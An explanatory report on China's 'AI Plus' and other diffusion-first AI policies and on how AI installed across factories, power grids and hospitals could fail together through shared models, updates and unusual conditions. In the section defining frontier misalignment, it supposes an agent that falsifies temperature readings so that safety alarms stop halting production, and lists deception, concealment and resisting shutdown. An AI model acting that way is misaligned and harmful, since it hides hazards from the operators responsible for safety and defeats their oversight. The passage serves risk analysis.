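# Safety risks of diffusion-first AI strategies in factories, power grids and hospitals

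## What is a diffusion-first AI strategy, and how is it said to change the risks?

A diffusion-first AI strategy is a national or industrial policy that prioritizes wide adoption of AI over advancing the most capable models. A government with this strategy puts its money, computing power and official attention into getting AI into factories, power grids, hospitals and offices, mostly using existing models. The alternative is to focus on advancing the frontier, the few most capable models at any given time, and count on the economic benefits to follow.

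Most governments do some of both. Singer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* points out that the United States and the United Kingdom also give priority to diffusion, though China aims to move faster. China has also been the most explicit about its priorities. In August 2025 the State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" (or AI+) plan, which covers six areas from scientific research to public administration and sets adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, called the plan part of a broader strategic bet.

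Sources disagree about how far China's diffusion-first strategy excludes frontier research. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, told a panel at Davos in January 2026 that the "AI+" plan doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Gong added that Beijing understands the importance of AGI but has emphasized adoption more, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) instead describes frontier research and diffusion as two inseparable pillars of the same plan. However, Johnson's explicit references to AGI come largely from city and provincial documents, and Johnson infers that the national plan shares this goal from its phrases about intelligent agents and scientific foundation models.

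A more practical test is where scarce resources go. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Sheehan expects AI Plus to be the Party's largest push in the coming years to mobilise money, chips, talent and bureaucratic energy for AI. Because the plan is directed towards applications, Sheehan thinks they are probably the Party's priority, but allows that the public focus on them could be a smokescreen. A country with a diffusion-first strategy ranks applications above frontier models, but it can still build frontier models and worry about their risks. In February 2025, for example, China launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, which a second Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis treats as evidence that Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk has become more concrete.

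The idea that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it owes much to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Ding argues that some states pulled ahead during three past industrial revolutions because they were better at spreading general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These technologies have uses in nearly every trade, so they lift a whole economy only after spreading through it over a long period. Ding argues that this favors countries with a broad base of ordinary engineering skill, regardless of who made the first breakthrough. The Soviet Union is Ding's cautionary example. By 1970 it led the world in research spending as a share of national product, yet a 1969 CIA assessment found no major branch of Soviet industry whose average technology in use matched that of the United States or Western Europe. *Explaining China’s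 Diffusion Deficit* (2024), Ding's essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, describes a similar weakness in China, which ranked eighty-third on an international index of access to and use of information technology, sixty-seven places behind the United States. Ding's theory concerns growth and national power, and does not address whether spreading AI widely also makes a country safer.

### The basic terms, in one factory

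Imagine a plant that dries milk into powder by spraying it into a tower of hot air. If the air gets too hot, the powder can catch fire or explode. For years, a controller has set the burner by fixed rules, such as opening the gas valve a little when the air leaving the tower is too cool. The owner now buys software that does the job better. It is a *learned model*, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote. The supplier started with a *foundation model*, a large model that a developer trains on broad data and that other firms adapt to many uses. It adapted this model with records from milk dryers and has sold the result to thirty plants. Other firms have adapted the same foundation model to schedule hospital beds and forecast electricity demand.

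*Correlated failure* means that failures at different plants coincide more often than they would if they were independent. The term doesn't specify the reason, which could be a heatwave. *Common-cause failure* is narrower. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as failures of several items, "which would otherwise be considered independent of one another", that result from a single cause. A note to the definition adds that the potential for such failures makes redundancy, or fitting a spare, less effective. The dryer has two thermometers so that it can run safely if one fails, but if a technician calibrates both against the same faulty reference, both read low and the second gives no protection. The University of Idaho's *Common cause failures* lists miscalibration as a typical shared cause, along with vibration, contaminants and poor maintenance.

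A bad update to the foundation model could make all thirty dryers go wrong in the same way, just as the faulty reference does with the two thermometers. Having a second copy of the model check the first would not help much. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that AI agents built on one base model can all fail on the same inputs, which undermines the reliability that extra agents are meant to add. Separate models may also fail together, and *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) treats this as a different level of risk from the failure of a single model used everywhere.

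*Functional safety* is the engineering discipline of ensuring that protective functions work when they are needed. IEC (2004), a short guide to the main IEC standard on the subject, uses the example of an electric motor. A device that senses overheating and cuts the power counts as functional safety because it protects the motor by responding correctly to an input. Heat-resistant insulation guards against the same hazard but does not count, because it does not respond to an input. In the milk plant, the equivalent of the power cut-off is a separate trip that shuts off the gas when the air passes a set temperature. Engineers have to specify what the trip must do and how likely it must be to do it. They express that likelihood as a *safety integrity level* (SIL), a grade from 1 to 4 that sets how rarely a safety function may fail. The trip is also a *protection layer*, one of several safeguards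 meant to stop an accident independently of the others. If someone later rewires the trip to take its temperature reading from the learned model, it will remain in place but will no longer be independent.

The owner can use the new software in two ways. In *advisory use*, the model recommends a burner setting on a screen and an operator decides whether to apply it, which gives the operator a chance to catch errors. In *closed-loop control*, the model's output goes directly to the gas valve, without a person approving each step. Even a model that only gives advice can fall within functional safety practice, if people act on the advice and a wrong answer could hurt someone. The IEC guide lists a decision support tool "where erroneous results affect safety" among its examples of safety-related systems, and it counts the critical actions of a human operator as part of the system.

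*Frontier misalignment* means a highly capable AI system pursuing aims its developers and users did not intend, with serious consequences. It differs from a malfunction, such as a model picking the wrong setting for an unusually wet batch. Suppose the company puts a frontier agent in charge of the whole production line and tells it to maximise output. When temperature alarms stop the line, the agent starts falsifying the readings that operators see, so that the alarms no longer interrupt production. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists giving false information, concealing undesirable actions and resisting shutdown as typical forms that misalignment could take. The falsified readings are far from the extreme case, which the report calls loss of control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

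### The thesis, in three claims

The thesis under examination is that putting adoption first moves serious risk away from misaligned frontier systems and towards many deployed systems failing together. It combines three claims:

- **(a)** Wide deployment raises the chance that many systems fail at once.
- **(b)** Wide deployment lowers the chance of a frontier system escaping human control.
- **(c)** The first change outweighs the second, or simultaneous failure replaces escape as the main danger.

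The claims need different evidence. Claim (a) needs a fair comparison, because thirty dryers with thirty crews were never fully independent. They already shared equipment makers, training manuals and often an electricity supply. Supporting the claim requires showing that a common model makes them even less independent, and by how much. Records of past incidents and measurements of how often models make the same mistakes are both relevant.

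Claim (b) depends on deployment slowing frontier research. It could do so because chips and engineers that a country uses for applications are not available to train a larger model. But deployment could also have the opposite effect. On Johnson's reading of Chinese policy, it supplies the commercial value and political legitimacy that sustain frontier work. If Johnson is right, successful deployment in factories would speed up the research that (b) expects it to displace.

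Claim (c) is the hardest to test because it requires measuring the effects described in (a) and (b) on a common scale, and there is no record of escaped frontier systems from which to estimate a frequency. It also combines two assertions, since "outweighs" means that total risk has risen, while "replaces" means only that the main danger has changed, which could be true even if total risk had fallen. If (a) is true and (b) is false, the country has added a new risk to its old one rather than shifting from one to the other.

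### Fewer failures, and a larger one

Claim (a) is about many systems failing at once, not about each system becoming less reliable. Suppose the new model is better than the old controller, so that every dryer stops less often. The average number of stoppages falls, but the chance of a very large failure depends heavily on whether the remaining stoppages are spread through the year or happen on the same day. Thirty independent plants all stop on the same day only if thirty unrelated things go wrong, whereas one fault in a shared model can stop them all. The country can therefore become more exposed to a day with no milk powder even as every owner truthfully reports better reliability.

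The damage also tends to grow faster than the number of failures. When one dryer stops, nearby plants take its milk and the supplier sends an engineer. When all thirty stop at once, no plant can take the milk, and the engineer has twenty-nine other sites to visit. Hospitals rely on each other in the same way, since an ambulance can divert to the next emergency department only if that one is working. For the same average number of failures, bunched failures also leave more days on which nothing goes wrong anywhere, so the record looks reassuring until many sites fail together.

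Safety engineers knew this long before machine-learning models arrived. Common-cause failures are one reason a classical reliability model "may dangerously underestimate risk", according to the University of Idaho textbook. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, concludes from operating experience and risk assessments at commercial plants that these failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable. They are failures of hardware and maintenance within single plants, so applying the lesson to separate companies that buy the same software requires a further inference.

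Economic theory supports part of that step. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than noisy, independent judgements would (recounted in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, 2026). Some experimental support comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), which put language-model agents into financial markets and fed them adversarial information. Tracking error was five to seven times what random noise alone produced, because the agents failed at the same time. This figure should not be applied to factories, because milk dryers, unlike traders, do not react to one another through prices. A power grid is a closer match, since one operator's action changes the conditions for the next.

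Insurers call the general problem accumulation risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) classes dependence on a handful of foundation model providers as a single point of failure, and distinguishes it from losses caused by a shared outside trigger and losses that arise when AI agents interact. Accumulation matters to insurers because a thousand small claims that would be ordinary business over a decade can be ruinous if they all arrive in one week.

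### Who holds which view

People who see adoption as the safer path tend to regard AI as a normal technology that institutions absorb gradually and can correct as they go. Many advocates of diffusion make no safety argument. Gong Ke, for example, spoke at Davos about creating value in production and daily life, and Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, urges American leaders to attend to adoption to compete with China.

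Critics who worry about fragile infrastructure think the rush to adopt AI is itself harmful. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that AI technologists use talk of an arms race and of speculative existential risk to discard safety thresholds that date from the nuclear age. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), which covers British finance, attributes the problem to concentration, because firms that each make a reasonable choice of supplier end up sharing a dependency that none of them can see or fix alone.

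Bengio and colleagues offer the best support for the view that the two risks add up. They describe widespread reliance on a few models as a source of single points of failure. They also say that the danger of losing control of a capable system depends on how critical its deployment setting is, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Energy grids are among their examples of critical settings. If both points are right, a single decision to connect a capable model to a grid can raise both risks.

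None of these positions makes accidents inevitable. China has a remarkably good safety record in civil aviation and nuclear power, although many analysts had considered it the most likely source of a major accident with an emerging technology. In a 2026 article, Ding and Dennis Li credit international industry associations for this record. They argue that in industries where one firm's accident damages the reputation of all the others, the associations press laggards to improve and help pay for the improvements. A nuclear operator, for example, knows that a meltdown anywhere will hurt its own business. It is much less clear that firms selling burner software to dairies see each other's accidents as a threat to their own business.

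## What are these strategies installing in factories, grids and hospitals?

Chinese ministries issued separate plans for energy, health care and manufacturing within five months of the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), the founding document of AI Plus. These sector plans are a better guide to what happens in plants and hospitals than the national adoption targets. The 2027 target of over 70% covers "new generation intelligent terminals, intelligent agents, and other applications", according to the Chinese government website's *The State Council issues the "Opinions on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). Terminals are devices such as smartphones and computers, and agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. A city could reach 70% mostly through phones and office software, without using AI to control any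 industrial equipment.

Some local governments have set earlier targets. Chongqing, a large municipality in the southwest, aims to pass 70% in 2026, a year before the national date, and 80% by 2027, according to its government office's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025). The municipal government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) sets the same goal for 2030 as the national programme, over 90%.

### Targets for models, agents and uses

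In September 2025, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), and the National Energy Administration issued an energy plan, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of "Artificial Intelligence+" Energy* (2025). The National Health Commission and four other authorities followed in November with a health plan. Wang Xiaoyu's *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (2025) reported the health plan's goals for 2027, and Xinhua's *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector* (2025) reported those for 2030.

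The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other bodies published the manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), in January. In April, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) and three other agencies added a second energy document, the *Action Plan for Promoting Two-Way Empowerment Between Artificial Intelligence and Energy* (2026). Much of it concerns electricity for data centres. A newspaper account, Wang Lin's *人工智能与能源加速“双向奔赴”* (2026), counts 29 main tasks in the plan.

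| Plan | Source | Goals for 2027 | Goals for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | NDRC | Five or more specialised large models in deep use; ten or more demonstration projects; 100 application scenarios; 100 technical standards | AI technology and applications generally at a world-leading level |
| Health care | Wang Xiaoyu; Xinhua | High-quality datasets and secure ways to share them | Diagnosis and treatment assistance in nearly all primary care; wide use of AI imaging in larger hospitals |
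| Manufacturing | MIIT | Three to five general-purpose models in deep use; 1,000 industrial agents; 500 application scenarios; 100 datasets | None |
| AI and energy | Wang Lin | First arrangements for shared datasets; gradual opening of high-value uses to AI suppliers | World-leading AI technology for energy; clean power for computing |

An "application scenario" is a defined job for AI, such as forecasting the output of a wind farm. The number of models is more relevant to correlated failure than the number of scenarios. The plan for Chinese manufacturing calls for three to five general-purpose models, but also for specialised models in every industry and small ones for niche tasks. A cement works might run a small kiln model derived from a cement-industry model, which is itself derived from a general one. Neither plan caps the number of suppliers, and the energy figure is a minimum.

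Other provisions encourage firms to choose similar systems. MIIT advises manufacturers to prefer mature products already proven in industry, and encourages leading companies to share their models up and down their supply chains. The NDRC looks for demonstration projects that others can easily copy. This is sensible for a small factory, since a system with a track record is less likely to be bad. But across thousands of factories, it probably leaves fewer distinct systems in use than if each firm had chosen independently.

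Hydropower already has a specialised model built on a general one. Science and Technology Daily's *“AI+电力”初步形成协同联动新格局* (2026) describes a river-flow model that the power company Huadian built for the Wu River using Huawei's cloud and Pangu weather model. A Huawei executive called it the first large-scale use of such a model for forecasting in a major river basin of karst, the porous limestone terrain that makes runoff hard to predict. The model forecasts flows up to 15 days ahead with a stated accuracy of over 85%. Other forecasting models built on Pangu could inherit some of the same weaknesses.

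In May 2026, the National Energy Administration published a first list of 51 high-value uses of AI in energy to carry out the September 2025 energy plan (*关于发布“人工智能+”能源高价值场景清单和组织开展试点申报工作的通知*, 2026). The notice's only named example is software that drafts and evaluates plans for the grid, which is office work. An energy company with one of the 51 uses can team up with an AI supplier and apply to run a pilot. Provincial authorities and the headquarters of central energy companies could each recommend up to ten projects by July 30, so the pilots were still being selected in the summer of 2026.

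### What is in place by late 2026

At a news conference in November 2026, Wang Ruomeng of the NDRC said China had built more than 10,000 advanced-level smart factories. "Advanced-level" is a grade in a tiered government scheme. Wang said these factories use AI widely for quality inspection, production monitoring and fault diagnosis, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026). The total does not show how many of the factories let a learned model control a process, and none of these three uses requires that.

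Energy shows a similar pattern. *China's first annual report on AI integration in the energy sector* (Seetao, 2026) summarises the National Energy Administration's first annual report on the subject, published in May 2026, which describes several specialised large models at work across the energy subsectors. For *人工智能与能源双向赋能 全链条重塑能源发展格局* (2026), Zhu asked specialists which uses have matured. Wu Wei, an energy economist at Xiamen University, named several, including forecasting of renewable output and demand, equipment monitoring, inspection of lines and power stations, fault identification and customer service. Wu said these uses have fairly stable data, clear boundaries and manageable risks, and are ready to spread. The investor Guo Tao said the coordination of many small solar and storage units is at the pilot stage, with trials only in some industrial parks of the Yangtze River Delta.

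China Daily reports that Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, blames slow AI adoption in manufacturing on strict data and reliability requirements, the variety of production settings, and cost. Yang does not see the models' limits as the main cause.

Zhu adds inconsistent industry standards, barriers to sharing data and a shortage of people who understand both energy and AI. Some of these obstacles also protect safety. A chemical plant that refuses a model because nobody can show how reliable it is has made a reasonable safety decision, even if it counts as slow adoption.

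Dong Peng, an electricity specialist whom Zhu also interviewed, recommends common data formats, model interfaces and evaluation methods. Common interfaces would make it cheaper both to replace a faulty model with another supplier's and to install one supplier's model everywhere, so their effect on correlated failure depends on how buyers use them.

### How close the models come to the equipment

Forecasting and inspection are the most common uses today. Mistakes by these models do harm only if someone or something acts on them. At the Dongtan coal mine in Shandong, for example, software monitors underground video and sets off lights and sirens when it detects a rule violation, a fault or another hazard. If the mine keeps its older gas detectors and patrols, a hazard the software misses does little extra harm. But if managers cut the patrols because the cameras seem good enough, the cameras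 become a protection layer, and their failure rate matters much more. MIIT rightly advises manufacturers to track both missed warnings and false alarms when choosing models for production.

Power grids have gone furthest in using AI to advise operators. State Grid, China's largest grid company, has a model called Guangming that helps its dispatchers, the staff who balance supply and demand. When the grid is heavily loaded, the model takes a few seconds to work out several ways to shift load between lines, then recommends the best one. A company official told Science and Technology Daily that dispatchers now adopt over 90% of its recommendations.

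That figure could mean that the advice is excellent, or that dispatchers under time pressure have stopped checking it closely. Suppose the model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong, and dispatchers reject 80. The adoption rate is 92% whether the 80 include all of the wrong ones or none. A useful safety measure would be the share of wrong recommendations that dispatchers catch, which the published figure doesn't provide.

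Most of the health plan also falls under inspection and advice. *China’s National Health Commission Issues “AI + Healthcare” Implementation Opinions* lists 24 uses in eight areas. Marking a suspicious shadow on a scan is similar to factory inspection, and suggesting a treatment is similar to what the dispatcher's assistant does. The plan's broadest target is for primary care, including village clinics. These clinics may gain the most from the help, but they have the fewest specialists to notice when it is wrong.

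Closed-loop control is much rarer in reports of deployed systems. The clearest case is in Suzhou, where an AI "virtual power plant" directly controls air conditioners, batteries and charging stations at many businesses as if they were one generator. Zhu reports that it cut demand by 30 megawatts within five minutes, which is a small amount for a provincial grid. The system is useful because it controls many devices together, but this also means a wrong command would reach all of them.

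Some products fall between advice and control. *AI helps boost energy sector's smart shift* (2026), from China's trade promotion council (CCPIT), describes a plant manager who typed in an urgent order and asked the system to charge the batteries while power was cheap. An AI agent produced a complete schedule within seconds. The manager chose the goal, but the way the plant has set up the system determines whether anyone checks the individual steps.

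The plans go well beyond current practice here. MIIT's plan calls for machine tools that perceive, learn, decide and act in a closed loop. It promotes using AI in the control of smelting and cement kilns, and calls for upgrades to distributed control systems, the networks of computers that run a plant's ordinary control loops. It also envisages adjustments within milliseconds in electronics assembly. The NDRC's plan aims for software that matches the power use of hydrogen production equipment to wind and solar output in milliseconds. No person can approve a step at that speed, so these uses are closed-loop even where the documents don't use the term.

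The NDRC's plan calls for "black screen" regulation of oil and gas pipelines, which a translator's note defines as automated control that needs little or no human input under normal circumstances. For nuclear plants, the plan calls for better one-button start-up and shutdown. Neither goal necessarily puts a learned model in direct control, since engineers have long automated such sequences with fixed rules. Where a model is used, it might only choose a target temperature or pressure, which a conventional controller then maintains within fixed limits. The plans rarely distinguish between these arrangements, although a bad output can do far more damage in some than in others.

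The NDRC also uses "closed-loop" for the management of hidden dangers in power equipment, where it means following a problem from discovery to repair. Counting every appearance of the term would therefore exaggerate how much control the plans give models.

Robots also bring a model's decisions into the physical world, because they move among people and equipment. MIIT's plan includes training grounds and model production lines for humanoid robots, and faster development of surgical robots. In energy, the NDRC calls for large-scale use of driverless mining trucks and more robots in radioactive, underwater and confined spaces. Existing examples are more specialised, such as a flying robot in Liuzhou that repairs broken strands on power lines. Several of these machines take people out of dangerous places, which is a safety benefit to weigh against the new risks.

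Overall, the strategies move AI from monitoring towards acting, but the official advice on timing is more cautious than their ambitions. An appendix to MIIT's plan tells companies to begin with business management and design, phase in production later, and test models in real production conditions before putting them into service. Dong expects a similar sequence on the grid. Inspection and demand forecasting would become fully automatic first, and provincial control rooms would later get systems that produce hundreds of options in minutes, each with a risk grade. Dong does not think AI can yet keep a large grid secure on its own, and sees people and machines working together as the best long-term arrangement.

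### What the safety clauses require

The State Council's opinions call for AI legislation, better security assessment and filing systems, and governance that varies with the level of risk, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*. The sector plans are more specific, but they can be hard to interpret because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from attack). Many of the plans' clauses concern security.

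MIIT's plan has the fuller set. It calls for:

- technical work on protecting industrial models and training data, and on detecting inputs that attackers have designed to fool a model;
- greater transparency and explainability, and fewer hallucinations, meaning false outputs that a model presents as fact;
- monitoring and early warning of AI risks, with standards for evaluation and emergency response;
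- guidelines for reporting and sharing information about risks across the production chain.

The appendix encourages companies to test large models regularly for hallucination, accuracy and robustness, and to filter the models' inputs and outputs.

Information sharing is the item most relevant to correlated failure. If a shared model misreads an unusual raw material at one kiln, a prompt report could let other plants switch the model off before they receive the same material. A report would help much less if a faulty update reached every kiln on the same night.

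Output filtering comes closest to a protection layer but is a weaker safeguard than a separate trip. In the milk-drying plant, a filter could reject an absurd burner setting but might accept a plausible one that is wrong because the model's thermometer reads low. A trip with its own thermometer would still shut off the gas. MIIT's plan does not require the filter to have its own source of information.

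The NDRC's energy plan says less about safety. It names "black-box algorithms" as a technical bottleneck and calls for more research on explainability, but does not make explainability a condition of deployment. It also proposes a testing platform for AI applications and a system of standards, with early standards for data governance, mixed computing hardware and the design of typical uses. According to Wang Lin, the April 2026 action plan goes further by calling for tests of how well AI performs in each use and for conditions that a technology must meet before it enters the energy sector.

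Neither the manufacturing plan nor the September 2025 energy plan mentions independent protection layers, diversity of models as a safeguard, or manual fallback (a way for people to run the equipment if the model fails). MIIT does encourage companies to combine different kinds of chips and build varied datasets, but for computing capacity and model quality. It also suggests keeping a library of candidate models, but for selecting the best solution rather than for having a different model ready if the first one fails.

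These omissions are weaker evidence than they may seem. Engineers don't look up the rules for a gas shut-off valve in an industrial policy, and existing safety rules still apply when a new plan doesn't repeat them. China also has a general document on AI risks, its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0. Policies outside an AI plan can also provide considerable protection, as they do for the power grid. In July 2026 the National Energy Administration issued a five-year power safety plan, reproduced in Zhao (2026), *国家能源局印发《电力安全生产“十五五”行动计划》*. It directs the industry to improve the grid's "three lines of defence", which in Chinese practice are relays that isolate a fault, controls that disconnect generators or customers to keep the grid stable, and last-resort measures that split the network to prevent a total collapse. The plan also calls for varied sources of black-start power, which are power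 stations that can restart a dead grid without outside electricity.

The power safety plan presents AI mainly as an aid. The tasks include predicting equipment faults, adding AI to safety tools and studying how large models could support safety decisions. Xinhua's *China intensifies digital push in energy sector amid AI boom* (2026) cites experts who see AI as key to making energy systems more resilient. They may be right about its average effect, but the plan's passages on AI do not require learned models to stay separate from the three lines of defence. The grid has independent protection today, and nothing in those passages would stop a company from gradually connecting learned models to it.

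In health care, Beijing's city plan prohibits AI from completely replacing the professional judgement of medical staff, Zhitong Finance (2025) reported. That keeps a clinician involved, but the word "completely" would still allow a doctor to approve nearly everything the AI suggests. The rule also does not ensure that a hospital can keep working at its normal pace when the software is down.

### How other countries' plans compare

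The European Commission's Apply AI Strategy of October 2025 covers a similar range of sectors, including manufacturing, energy and health care. It encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions, and directs about €1 billion towards adoption. One of its health projects is a network of medical screening centres that use AI.

The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 treats slow adoption by large, established organisations as a bigger obstacle than any shortage of models, which is close to Yang's diagnosis of Chinese manufacturing. To speed adoption, it proposes creating places where companies can test AI tools under regulators' supervision, and developing standards in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture. It separately proposes a centre for sharing information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Like MIIT's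 reporting guidelines, the centre would help organisations learn from one another's problems, although its focus is on attacks.

Much of the British AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 concerns public services. It recommends that government bodies scan for promising tools, pilot them, and scale up the ones that work. UK policy on AI in energy is at an earlier stage. The UK government's *Vision for an AI-enabled clean energy system* (2026) came out in September as an open call for evidence, a year after China set numerical goals for models and uses in the same sector.

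Unlike the Chinese plans, these three set no quotas for models or agents in factories and grids, so their governments put less direct pressure on companies to install something by a fixed date. Companies may still converge on a few suppliers for commercial reasons such as price and reputation, and a fault in a popular product would spread just as far without a government target.

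## How can separate installations fail at the same time?

A fault in a shared product affects only the sites that use it, so the danger depends on how much the sites have in common. Even a small common element makes the worst days much worse, as a calculation with round numbers shows.

### A thousand sites and one common trigger

If 1,000 sites that use AI, such as factories or clinics, each have a 0.001 probability of failing on any given day, an average of one site fails per day. If the sites fail independently, the daily number stays close to that average. About 37% of days pass without any failure, and the chance of ten or more failures on one day is about 1 in 10 million. Such a day would occur roughly once every 25,000 years on average.

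Now suppose that a tenth of each site's failure probability comes from a shared trigger, which occurs with probability 0.0001 a day and stops every site. The remaining 0.0009 is still independent. The average is still one failure a day, with 0.9 from independent failures (1,000 × 0.0009) and 0.1 from the trigger (1,000 × 0.0001). But all 1,000 sites now fail together about once every 10,000 days, or 27 years, and a day with ten or more failures is nearly a thousand times as likely as when all failures were independent.

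Past failures would provide little warning. Days without any failure become slightly more common, at about 41%. The trigger is rare enough to have a 69% chance of not occurring in a given decade, so ten years without it are consistent with either case. An inspector who studies a single site cannot tell the cases apart, because its failure rate is 0.001 in both.

The tenth is only an illustration, and few real triggers would reach every site. But even a trigger that stopped 100 of the 1,000 sites at once would stop far more than independent failures plausibly could.

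### One base model under many products

An adapted model can keep a weakness of the general model it came from. Suppose a general model misreads temperature data when sensors send it in an unusual form after a dip in the power supply. A supplier adapts the model to cement kilns with records from normal running, and twenty cement companies adapt it again with their own records. Training corrects mistakes on the kinds of data it includes, and none of these records contains a power dip, so the weakness probably survives both rounds. The twenty kilns normally run differently because each is adjusted to its own limestone and fuel. But if a power dip hits the whole province, all twenty models receive the same unfamiliar input in the same second and could misread it together.

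China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 warns that defects in open-source base models could spread as users fine-tune the models, or train them further on their own data. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find the proposed remedy unsatisfying because it only calls for stronger assessment of how such flaws spread. The framework is also non-binding guidance.

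Experiments suggest that whether systems inherit a base model's faults depends on how developers adapt it. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) compared how often every system fails the same person with the rate expected from the systems' individual error rates. To the researchers' surprise, building on a shared foundation model did not always make outcomes more alike. Outcomes were consistently more alike after linear probing than after fine-tuning. Linear probing leaves the base model unchanged and trains only a simple final step on top of it. A supplier that saves money by training only this final step may therefore keep more of the base model's faults. The tests used one image model and one language model from before 2022, and neither controlled any equipment.

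A list of suppliers does not always show that two models have a common origin. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants a small, fast model for its control room might put 100,000 questions to a large model and train the small one to reproduce the answers. The student can have a different name, size and internal design, so a buyer who installs both may believe that one can check the other. But the student's training data contain any errors in the teacher's answers.

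Student models are well known to reproduce their teacher's typical answers, because the method is designed to make them do so. The wider consequences are less certain. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) argues that when developers train on AI-generated material, one model's biases or vulnerabilities may spread through a whole ecosystem. This is plausible, but it rests on an argument about supply chains, not on measurements.

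*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a more suggestive finding. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, each got about 22% of the questions in one test collection wrong. On the questions both got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, and the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. Distillation could explain the match, but so could an unannounced common base model. Student models could plausibly inherit the rare failures that would stop a plant, but this is unproven, and the conditions that cause those failures may never have come up in the questions put to the teacher.

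Models without a common ancestor can also resemble each other. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* attributes this to similar internal designs, similar training methods and overlapping data, such as the same large collections of web pages.

### Faulty updates and lost suppliers

An update can break many working systems within minutes. This happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites (Cloudflare, 2025). Its network uses a learned model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Cloudflare lists the traits the model considers in a file, which it regenerates every few minutes and sends to every machine. That morning, a change in database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries. The traffic software normally used about 60 traits and had room for 200. The longer file exceeded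 that limit, so the software crashed and websites across the network returned error pages. Engineers restored most traffic about three hours later.

The fault was in the system that updated the learned model, not in the model itself, so tests of the model's accuracy would not have found it. A supplier that sends nightly updates to a thousand kilns needs a similar system.

In a smaller case, the Texas grid operator, ERCOT, upgraded its main demand-forecasting system on 6 December 2022, and the new version counted the effect of holidays twice, S&P Global (2023) reported. People usually use less electricity on holidays, so the error pushed forecasts down. The supplier, Itron, denied that its software was at fault and said ERCOT had not had a chance to test the changes thoroughly. Itron's software forecasts about 65% of peak demand across nine North American grid operators, so a bad release could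 affect several of them. S&P Global reports the double-counting only in Texas.

A site that reaches its AI model through another company's computers can also lose access when the model itself is working. During the Cloudflare outage, most people could not log in through the company's Access service, while anyone already logged in could continue. If a hospital group had kept its bed-planning assistant behind that service, staff already logged in could have kept using it, but most of those starting a shift could not have opened it. Every other hospital using the same login service would have had the same problem at the same time.

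Suppliers can cause a similar break by choice. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that when a provider retires or abruptly withdraws a widely used model, the risks of many businesses may shift together. One firm can often switch to a substitute, but if thirty hospital groups name the same second supplier as their fallback, that supplier may not have the computing capacity to take them all at once. *The AI Resilience Gap* argues that firms should judge substitutes with the whole sector in mind, although no single firm can fully observe the sector.

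### Conditions that are new to every model

Sites with different suppliers can fail together when conditions go beyond anything in their models' training data. Just before Christmas 2022, Winter Storm Elliott brought record drops in temperature to North America. Grid operators usually aim to forecast demand to within 3%. According to S&P Global, the Midwest's operator underestimated its peak demand by 5.5%, ERCOT and the large eastern operator PJM each missed by 8%, and the Southwest Power Pool, on the central plains, had a 9% error. E&E News' *Why the U.S. needs a grid that’s ‘bigger than the weather’* cites the official inquiry's finding that several utilities in the Southeast made forecasts that were more than 10% too low.

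These operators did not all use the same software. The Southwest Power Pool, for example, combined two outside products with its own system. But all the forecasts depended heavily on past weather, which included little that resembled this storm. The Midwest's operator found no December day in its historical data with temperatures close to those expected for 23 December. PJM blamed an unprecedented temperature drop that coincided with a holiday and a weekend. Some of the error probably came from the weather forecasts that went into the demand models. An ERCOT executive told the board that the cold came deeper and faster than the national weather models had forecast.

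The storm is good evidence that separate forecasting systems can err in the same direction on the same day. It is weaker evidence that learned models are to blame, since an experienced human forecaster would have relied on the same history. Showing that learned models made the errors more alike would require running the older methods on the same days and comparing the errors of both.

A hospital model was in a similar position when Covid-19 arrived. The model monitors patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the risk looks high. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted its alerts about three weeks before and three weeks after the first Covid case in each of four health systems. Alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of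 Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported getting too many.

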